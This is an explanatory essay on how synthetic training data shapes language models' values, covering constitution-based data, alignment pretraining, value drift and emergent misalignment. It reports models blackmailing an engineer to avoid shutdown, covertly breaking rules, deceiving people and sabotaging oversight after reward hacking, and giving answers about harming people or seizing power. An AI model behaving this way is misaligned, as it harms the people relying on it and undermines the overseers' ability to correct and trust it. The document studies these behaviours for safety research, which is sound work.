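Changes in vocabulary are easier to track than changes in opinion. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found in 2024 that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, so the increase may not reflect a change in how they normally talk. Using a new word is also weak evidence that a speaker's opinions have changed.

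### When the human baseline moves

If people start to write like models, the usual measures of text drift can give the wrong result. In a hypothetical case, 1% of human essays contain "delve", compared with 20% of a model's. The KL divergence for this feature is about 0.18. Some years later, the word appears in 12% of human essays and 25% of a new model's.

| Comparison | Human essays with "delve" | Model essays with "delve" | KL divergence |
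|---|---|---|---|
| Early model, early human writing | 1% | 20% | 0.18 |
| Later model, later human writing | 12% | 25% | 0.05 |
| Later model, early human writing | 1% | 25% | 0.24 |

The later model is further from the early human writing than its predecessor was. But a developer who compares each model with the human writing of its day would report that the distance had shrunk by more than two thirds, entirely because people had come to write more like the models.

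Wyllie and colleagues found a similar problem in their chain of classifiers. Each classifier appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair when judged by its predecessor's labels, even as the chain drifted from the original data.

One remedy is to keep a dated archive of human writing from before chatbots and measure every model against both the archive and recent text. Recent text may contain undetected AI writing, which would make models look closer to people than they are. The archive can make models look further from people than they are, because people change their language and moral views for reasons unrelated to AI, and a model that kept up with those changes would score worse against older writing.

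### Intended narrowing and recovered variety

Developers want models to lose some of the tails of the human distribution. If 5% of human replies to a plea for help are insults, a model that never insults anyone is further from that distribution, but most users will be glad of it. A diversity score counts lost insults the same way as a lost religious view, so someone has to judge which losses are acceptable, which is easy for abuse and much harder for unpopular opinions.

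A model may still give a view on request that it doesn't give by default. Models compared time to 37 things in the metaphor experiment, and 26 of these appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased measured variety. Changing the sampling method helped less in Jiang and colleagues' tests. With a method designed to promote variety, 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 for similarity.

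Asking for alternatives puts the work on the user, who may not know what is missing. Recovering anything the model has lost altogether would still require new human text. Jarvis and colleagues cite estimates that paying people for the text in a training set would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

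## Synthetic data written to instil values

Most developers couldn't afford to pay people to write a whole training set, but they could pay a few people to write down some principles. A model can then turn those principles into millions of words about an assistant that follows them. Developers who do this are trying to use synthetic data to bring a model closer to human values.

The persona selection model implies that a model learns how an AI behaves partly from stories about machines that turn on their makers. If so, training it on synthetic text about better-behaved machines could bring its behaviour closer to what people want, even though the training data would resemble human writing less.

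### From principles to training data

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted an assistant that would object to harmful requests and explain why, instead of answering evasively. They replaced the human judgements of harmfulness used in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution.

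Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, and one of the assistant's principles is to respect people's privacy. The model's first answer explains how to do it. The developers have the model criticise that answer using the principle and then rewrite it. The new answer declines and suggests talking to the partner. The developers fine-tune a model on many such rewrites. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and its choices replace human judgements of harm in reinforcement learning.

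Outsiders can read a list of principles far more easily than thousands of separate judgements, and developers can edit the list without collecting new labels. But a model now does the selecting, so training will probably move the new model towards that model's interpretation of the principles, including its mistakes.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which it says Claude itself uses to create many kinds of synthetic training data. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Claude does this partly by simulating chats to which its guidelines apply.

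*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic also produces documents that resemble ordinary web pages. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then splits them into several thousand narrower types, such as a French podcast known for doubting AI progress. It drafts documents of each type using the constitution as a reference. A new instance of Claude rewrites every draft to fit the constitution better, and a final step scores the results and filters out the weak ones. The developers train a base model on these documents before teaching it to chat.

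The instructions tell Claude to write in a range of tones and to include documents that criticise the constitution. They forbid invented facts about the outside world, since a model trained on them might repeat them. They also ban names such as Chen, Smith and Sarah to avoid repetition, which is a small precaution against loss of diversity.

Anthropic developed these methods after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training on a large set of constitution documents and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

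Examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect by themselves. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well. The average rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that violates the developers' intentions, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

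In another dataset, which was much less like the tests, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, reducing the rate to about 1%. Most of the benefit came from the last step in making the data, in which Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each answer. Without that step, the rate was 19%, not much better than before the training.

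### Adding good and bad machines to pretraining

Claude had already been trained on a great deal of human writing about AI, so Anthropic's results can't show how much that writing had shaped it. To find out, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses better data.

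The researchers trained one model on the ordinary data. For another, they removed most text about AI, along with text about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, together about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more received the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents included news articles, research papers and film plots, and described an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

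The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which served an aim such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios, with an average of thousands per scenario. The other scenarios came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
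|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect that carried over to the textbook scenarios, while the bad ones had a small effect that didn't carry over. Choosing at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model only slightly preferred the better action. On average, the bad documents erased that preference without creating a clear one for misbehaviour.

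The synthetic data may have mattered so much, at only 1% of the data, because it was a much larger share of the text about AI. The filter removed about 46.5 billion tokens, so 5 billion synthetic tokens would make up roughly a tenth of the text about AI in pretraining, and probably far more of the text about an AI facing this kind of choice.

Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues note that their good documents often show an AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it, whereas filtered data contains few such decisions. If they are right, developers can improve a model's behaviour without removing the unpleasant parts of human writing from its training data.

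All four models then went through the same post-training, with fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on good documents 9%. The model trained on bad documents now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. When they added the bad documents later in training, however, some of the harm lasted.

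Good documents also worked when they were added only in the final 1% of the base model's training, which used about a tenth as much synthetic text. The misalignment rate after post-training was then 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout. Models trained on good documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. The documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in other situations too.

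These models were much less capable than the leading ones, and the researchers could afford only one training run of each kind. A multiple-choice answer shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model itself does during a long task.

### How far the training carries

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had the same reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but no safety training.

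The three models still ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, but with smaller gaps between them. In more realistic chats, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. The model trained on good documents was less prone to blackmail, but the one trained on bad documents showed more concern for human well-being. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tasks that required tools.

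OpenAI suggests that any writing about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, so that it learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. That could explain why even the bad documents sometimes helped. OpenAI also warns that such documents might teach a model to recognise tests, in which case its scores could improve without its behaviour improving. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's results, although Anthropic published the blackmail scenario only after its experimental models had finished pretraining.

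Kutasov and colleagues found, by contrast, that the benefit of constitution documents survived reinforcement learning. But their reinforcement learning used harmlessness tasks, which encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. The documents also differed. Anthropic's explained the principles and character of a particular assistant, while OpenAI's told stories about fictional AIs making one choice or the other. The two results are compatible, and neither shows whether the benefit of Anthropic's documents would survive long training on mathematics and code alone.

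A value can also fade under ordinary fine-tuning. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion for animals because developers rarely train for it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 3,000 synthetic documents and compared it with a copy trained on questions and compassionate answers. On their 26-question test, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%.

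They then fine-tuned both on unrelated instructions. After 2,500 examples the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, so the documents' advantage had gone. The original comparison was also uneven, because the first model had learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh started with a model that already followed instructions, and they think this may be why the value faded in their experiment but not in the one by Tice and colleagues.

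The value did spread to new subjects. The animal documents never mentioned people, but models trained on them also showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density did. This difference survived further instruction training.

The model that wrote the documents also affected the score. With identical templates, documents by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast. Each score comes from a single training run, and the same Gemini model graded the answers, so the grading may have been biased towards its own phrasing.

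### Stances that nobody chose

Synthetic data can instil views even when developers don't intend it to. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. They repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

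Fine-tuning had the largest effect, and it came early. When a Llama model was trained on WildChat conversations, the neutral share of its answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers, instead raised the supportive share by 15 points. The models moved towards the leanings of their data, as 72% of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

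Developers normally use these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions. In both cases a model wrote the answers, and the next model learned opinions from that model's habits. Unintended traits can pass between generations in a similar way.

Preference optimisation with two popular datasets then changed the stances very little. The chosen and rejected answers in those datasets tended to express the same views and differed mainly in style, so they provided little training signal to shift the model's stance on immigration. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. Training on these pairs with DPO strongly reinforced a stance the model already tended to express, but moved it only part of the way towards one it did not. PPO hardly changed the model's stance, probably because of its KL penalty, and weakening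 the penalty allowed larger changes.

A developer who wants to instil a value through preference training therefore needs pairs of answers that differ on that value. The study did not cover pretraining, so its finding that fine-tuning sets a model's stances applies only to the stages it compared.

### Control in either direction

The same techniques can instil opposite values. Tice and colleagues used one pipeline to produce documents about both good and bad AIs, and Bhatia and colleagues could train a model for or against a position by swapping the labels on their pairs. Next-token prediction works the same way on a cruel document as on a humane one. Synthetic data gives developers more choice over a model's values, but it ties the model to human values only if developers choose those values.

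At least in pretraining, the bad documents had a much weaker effect than the good ones. Tice and colleagues add that someone who wanted a misaligned model could get one by simpler means. Still, *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data* (2025) lists malicious actors, spontaneous biases and value drift among the dangers of synthetic data, though it also proposes using such data to counter them.

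Beren Millidge welcomes the control that synthetic data gives developers. In *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* (2024), he points out that developers hardly know what is in the web text they use, whereas they can design a synthetic dataset and, in theory, audit it. They could leave out dangerous knowledge and examples of bad conduct, so that a user who got round the model's safeguards could not draw out either. They could also show the values they want in many situations, test whether the model applies those values in new situations, and revise the data. He expects that models will eventually rarely train on real human data, perhaps only in a final stage that accustoms them to the real world.

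He would even train a model on data that describes a slightly false world. The data might, for instance, include a security flaw that developers had already fixed. If the model later tried to exploit the flaw, the developers would learn of its intentions without coming to harm.

The experiments so far support only part of this. Adding good examples worked well, but a model trained with most text about AI removed still picked the misaligned action in 31% of the matched scenarios. Control over the data is also less complete than it looks if a model writes it, because that model's habits carry over into the text, as the supportive lean in Alpaca suggests.

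Millidge also sees it as an advantage that a model trained on such data could not represent values other than the intended ones, because nobody could then persuade the model to adopt them. But such a model would be a poor adviser to people with minority views. To help a patient who has a religious objection to a medical treatment, an assistant needs to understand the objection, whatever its developers think of it.

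### Whether models might reject the documents

The online essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that very capable models might recognise stories and articles invented to instil values. Models can often work out where a text comes from, and nothing else in the training data refers to these documents. Some research suggests that models learn to judge a document's quality and give less weight to poor ones. A model that understood its own situation might therefore discount the invented documents.

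The greater risk, according to the essay, is the character such a model might adopt instead. In many stories, children rebel after discovering that their parents raised them on lies. A model that knew its developers had fabricated part of its training data might see itself in that role and learn to deceive them. Moderately capable models wouldn't have this problem, so success with them wouldn't reveal it. The essay presents all this as speculation.

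One commenter replied that no evidence supports the prediction, and that a model with no prior leaning towards good behaviour seems more likely to resent its later training. The commenter added that developers could tell the model the stories are synthetic, citing a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues which found that the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well this kind of training works. The essay's author answered that the same study found that implanted beliefs are brittle when they contradict basic knowledge of the world, and that it used about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with 11 billion for alignment pretraining.

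Another commenter doubted that a model would be aware of its situation during pretraining, when the documents have their effect. The commenter added that the model would later have to remember the documents in detail, and would have no reason to single them out from the other synthetic data it had seen. The author replied that documents presented as descriptions of the world interfere with a model's beliefs about it, unlike data for teaching a skill.

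The objection seems to depend more on deception than on the use of synthetic text. It is strongest against Millidge's false worlds, which are meant to mislead. It also applies to the animal study, whose document template credited supportive findings to institutions picked at random from a list. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found such appeals to authority especially effective, at least on an 8-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's openly fictional stories and its ban on invented facts involve less deception, although the company designs other documents to pass for web pages.

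Nobody in the exchange could point to an experiment in which a model recognised such documents and turned against its developers, so the argument is unresolved. A commenter suggested giving more weight to real documents that might encourage cooperation. This would avoid fabrication, but there may be too few such documents.

### Whose principles they are

In practice, particular companies control what models experience in training, though Millidge writes that humanity will. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith are its lead authors, and Anthropic also thanks external reviewers. Several Claude models are listed as authors too, so even the written principles are not wholly human work. OpenAI's specification covers many of the same topics.

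Publishing a constitution lets people check whether a model's behaviour is intended and complain if it isn't, but it doesn't let them decide what the constitution says. This matters more when a model generates training documents from it. Anthropic's largest mixture of constitution documents and stories came to more than 300 million tokens, so a debatable phrase in the constitution could influence thousands of documents, none of them written by someone who disagrees with it. Claude can write a sceptical blog post on request, but that is a weak substitute for one written by a real sceptic.

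Tice and colleagues do not study which values to instil, and they note that bad actors could use any method of shaping values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh want developers to disclose what they add to pretraining and to involve a range of affected groups in deciding which values to encode.

Their own test marks an answer down for suggesting that some animals deserve less care because of their species or how people use them. Many people believe that a dog deserves more care than a chicken, though some philosophers think they are wrong. A model that improves on this test may have better values than most people, but its views have moved away from theirs.

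## Whether distance from human text means distance from human values

In the animal-welfare experiments, a model's views moved away from most people's because the researchers wanted them to. Model collapse raises the possibility that a model's values could move without anyone choosing the direction. An argument that runs from collapse to alien goals needs four premises:

1. Each round of training on model output takes a model's text further from human writing.
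2. As the text moves away from human writing, the model's values move away from human values.
3. The model remains capable while this happens.
4. Nothing else in its training corrects the change.

If all four conditions held, repeated training on synthetic data would eventually produce a competent system with goals that people would find alien. But the conditions are hard to satisfy together, because the clearest cases of text drift come from models that no longer work properly.

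### A formal version of the argument

In *A Criminology of Machines*, the criminologist Campedelli (2025) puts part of this argument into equations. He asks whether theories of human crime will apply to AI agents that deal mainly with one another. If the agents simply imitate people, those theories may be enough. But he expects developers to run short of human text and use more synthetic data, which could give the agents habits foreign to human experience.

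His toy model mixes human and synthetic training data in the same way as Xie and Hu's equation, with α as the human share at step t. The distance between the model's behaviour and typical human behaviour is

$$\delta_t = \mathrm{Dist}\big(B(M_t),\, B_H\big)$$

where B(M) is the distribution of a model's observable outputs, B with the subscript H is the human equivalent, and Dist is any suitable statistical distance, such as KL divergence. Campedelli assumes that α falls over time and that δ rises as it does. In the article he writes that he shows this divergence, but his supplement introduces the rise in δ as a hypothesis and doesn't derive it.

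Developers choose the human share of the training data, so they can keep it high even if the web fills with AI text. In the experiments with rephrased pages, models learned general text best when about two thirds of the data was original human text, although the best share for code and mathematics was far lower. Even if the human share falls, it could level off well above zero.

Even a falling human share need not increase the distance. Suppose each new model adds an error of 0.01 to the average error of its training data. With a constant human share α, the total error settles at 0.01/α, which is 0.02 if half the data is human and 0.033 if 30% is. Lowering the share therefore increases the error if nothing else changes. But if a better model or a verifier also halved the error each model adds, the total would settle at about 0.017, below the original 0.02.

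Campedelli expects the loop to end in a stable state with δ above zero, and he calls that state non-human-like. But δ is above zero for every imperfect model, even one trained only on human text. It also covers all of a model's output, so a new preference for "however" over "but" could raise it more than a change in the model's goals would. The toy model therefore can't show that values drift along with text.

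Campedelli argues that when several agents exchange data, the errors of one can spread to all the others. This is a real danger for errors that the agents share, but independent errors would partly cancel if each agent trained on a mixture of many agents' output. He calls the exercise stylised, and it is most persuasive for the extreme case in which human data almost vanish from training and nothing else keeps the models from drifting.

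### Strange text without a known change of values

Some models have drifted a long way from ordinary writing for reasons unrelated to collapse. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a reasoning model that it trained from a base model by reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a required format. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

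R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, but DeepSeek reported no accompanying change in what the model favoured or refused. DeepSeek was mainly measuring skill, so it could have missed such a change. Still, mixing languages is not by itself evidence of new goals, because a model that has learned from both Chinese and English text can use either to solve an equation.

Researchers had seen a similar effect in much simpler agents. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained programs to bargain over books, hats and balls. The programs learned from human negotiations and then practised against each other for points. When both kept learning, their messages stopped resembling English, so the researchers let only one of them learn during practice. The programs were still bargaining for the points that the researchers had trained them to maximise, although some newspapers reported that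 they had invented a secret language.

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela trained one agent to translate French into English and a second to translate that English into German. The English drifted because the reward depended on the German, and nothing in it required the English to remain good. A penalty for unlikely English helped keep the grammar intact, but words could still change meaning in sentences that looked normal, and the best results also required tying the sentences to pictures.

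More recent models show milder oddities. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 model used words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in peculiar ways. The study also found that o3 sometimes broke rules covertly, but it did not establish that the vocabulary was connected to the rule-breaking.

Strange reasoning text would matter even if a language model's values stayed the same, because developers read the reasoning to find out what the model is doing. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their persona selection model predicts that this text will stay readable. It should remain recognisable if the language model treats its reasoning as the thoughts of the Assistant character. There is less reason to expect recognisable text if the language model treats its reasoning as a private calculation that helps it write the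 character's lines.

A change in wording sometimes brings other changes with it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. In their explanation, the training text suggested a particular kind of author, and the model took on that author's other characteristics. On this account, a small change in style that suggests a cruel author could affect a model's values more than a large change that suggests nothing about the author.

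### Fluent text with changed values

A model's values can also change while it still writes ordinary English. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known example, emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. Unlike a model trained on secure code, the resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some about harming people or taking over the world.

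In the usual test, another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish doesn't count. The original study's headline misalignment rate was about 20%, on eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

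Fine-tuning on bad advice often misaligns a model more than fine-tuning on bad code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight test questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. Gemma 3 27B had the highest rate after training on the medical answers, and only about 5% of its answers were incoherent.

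Several groups have looked inside such models for the cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also points to a common mechanism. Of the five highest-ranked attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between tokens) in each fine-tuned model, three were in the same place in every model.

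Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated similar patterns. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. The misaligned models had therefore moved towards characters that human writers invented. These characters' values are bad but familiar to people, and a model could adopt them while producing text that closely resembles human fiction.

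Fine-tuning on the villain documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same material did. This difference can't be attributed to synthetic data alone, because the rewriting changed the format as well as the author. When the assistant gives a villainous answer to a user's question, the answer is evidence about the assistant rather than a description of someone else, as a villain's speech in a story would be.

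Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data was less dangerous. It made models broadly misaligned only if they had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned.

### How robust the effect is

Later studies disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models trained on insecure code they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two models, stopping after 8 of 40 steps preserved 93% of the new coding skill without a significant loss of alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can mostly avoid the problem by not training for too long.

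But Vetter and colleagues found the effect in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, probably because they trained them on bad advice. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found no clear relationship between the effect and model size. Models trained on insecure code showed the effect at an average rate of zero on the eight standard questions, but a broader test found that they had become more discriminatory.

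Some of the reported effect may come from details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in answer length explained most of this. It also found that, once length was corrected for, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles.

Training on harmless data can also lead a model to give misaligned answers, as training on harmful data does. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained one model on aesthetic preferences and counted 54 misaligned answers among 918 coherent ones, or 5.9%. That is comparable to some published rates for models trained on malicious code. However, the model wrote 1,200 answers, so nearly a quarter were too incoherent to count. That much incoherence makes it harder to be sure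 that the misaligned answers reflect a change of values.

These doubts affect how often developers should expect emergent misalignment, but the results for GPT-4o and Gemma 3 still show that a model's values can change a lot while it continues to write well.

### Whether a drifted model stays capable

Collapse usually damages a model's abilities as well as its text. Models in the replace loops lost facts, repeated themselves and eventually produced gibberish. Even when a trait grew across generations, the models' answers often became incoherent. A model in that state might do harm by giving wrong information, but it couldn't carry out a complicated plan.

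A model in the early stage of collapse could still be competent, because it has lost only the tails. But it is left with the most common views and habits in its data. That might make it conventional and unfair to minorities, which is very different from giving it goals that no human has.

Reinforcement learning is a better way to get a capable model with strange properties. Rewarding correct answers maintains or improves ability while leaving unscored properties free to change. R1-Zero's language is an example, since its reasoning became less readable as the model became much better at mathematics.

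For this to be an argument about goals, there has to be a reason the goals would change. A value that training doesn't score could stay the same. The danger is greater if bad conduct raises a model's score, for example when the model tampers with the tests that check its code. Wang and colleagues found that learning to cheat on real programming tasks did not make a model broadly misaligned, but did make it more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight. In such a case the reward determines the direction of the change, which can happen without synthetic text from earlier generations of models.

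Fine-tuning can also change conduct without much loss of ability. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning. If r is the rate of a behaviour before and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now behaves badly every time. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

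| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Ability (percentage points) | Coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Gemma-4-31B is the most troubling case because it became considerably more deceptive while its ability and coherence hardly changed. A developer who checked only those two would have missed the increase in deception. Even before fine-tuning, the models scored as deceptive at rates between 46% and 70%. For a model that started at 50%, a shift of 0.425 would mean a new rate of about 71%.

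Ministral's large shift is harder to interpret because the model also became less capable. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method, LoRA, reached only part of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once and used other models to judge the answers.

### What might correct the drift

Developers usually intervene in the training loop. They keep human data in the mix, apply KL penalties, test new models and retrain them when something looks wrong. Wang and colleagues completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on about 200 harmless examples. If that held generally, correcting a known fault would take little data.

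A correction may also hide a fault instead of removing it. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Jan Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies that developers use. All three reduced the rate of misaligned answers, but some misalignment came back in particular contexts, including harmless ones.

Subliminal learning can also get past checks on the training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud and colleagues repeated their number experiment with a misaligned teacher, made by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make a student model misaligned. A list of numbers has no tone or opinions to check, so only tests of the student would reveal the problem. The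 later work on LoRA suggests that the effect may depend on the fine-tuning method.

The claim that nothing corrects the drift is therefore too strong, but correcting a drift in values depends on testing for it. A developer who measures only fluency and exam scores might keep both high while the model's values change.

### How much human text contributes to a model's goals

The dispute about drift builds on an older one about whether training on human text gives a model human goals in the first place. Under the persona selection model, the answer is mostly yes, because an assistant is a character learned from human writing. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is and describe a range of possibilities.

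On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, it is like a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction that wears the character as a mask and could take it off. An intermediate view is that training might produce a simple mechanism that chooses among characters. If a company rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the mechanism could learn to present whichever character held each user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

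In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was tossing a coin. Heads meant the user would ask a question about dice, and tails meant they would ask for a program for poisoning a city's water. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. After post-training, the Assistant's preferences apparently affected even text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations strongly favour either end of the range.

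Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more confident that human data helps. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they argue that moral judgements appear throughout the text that models learn from and are simple enough for children to grasp. They therefore expect a model to learn human values early, before it is capable enough to be dangerous. They add that developers can directly adjust everything inside a network, which nobody can do to a person.

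Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue, in effect, that a model can learn what people value without coming to value it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky notes that predicting text is a different task from writing it. A scientist only has to write down the result of an experiment, while a model predicting the paper has to work out what the result would be. Success at this task doesn't require a mind like the scientist's. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares argue that training for a behaviour can produce unexpected drives. For example, people evolved a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and later invented sweeteners that supply none.

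In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues that pretraining turns what people write directly into what a model writes, which helps explain why today's chatbots behave in familiar ways. But he expects this reassurance to disappear in systems that get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning. Such systems can find their own ways to earn reward without human examples, and the most effective way might be ruthless.

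The disagreement affects how much the synthetic share of the training data matters. If Belrose and Pope are right, synthetic text is safe to the extent that it preserves the moral content of human writing, even if its style changes. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even training a model entirely on human text gives little assurance that it will have human values, so replacing some of that text changes the risk only slightly. On Byrnes's view, the source of a model's abilities matters most. Synthetic data could then do harm by teaching a new model to imitate reasoning that an earlier model developed through reinforcement learning.

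Reinforcement learning might also change the Assistant character itself. A commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues pointed to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress in which heavy reinforcement learning distorts the existing character instead of replacing it. Such a model might keep the Assistant's manner long after its priorities had changed. Forethought notes that people disagree about whether a fast succession of self-improving models would inevitably drift towards something inhuman.

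Researchers could help decide between these views by pretraining several models on different shares of human text, giving them all the same reinforcement learning, and then testing what they pursue. OpenAI's midtraining experiment partly followed this design, but it varied only a small set of documents about AI, so it can't show what would happen if most of the human text were missing.
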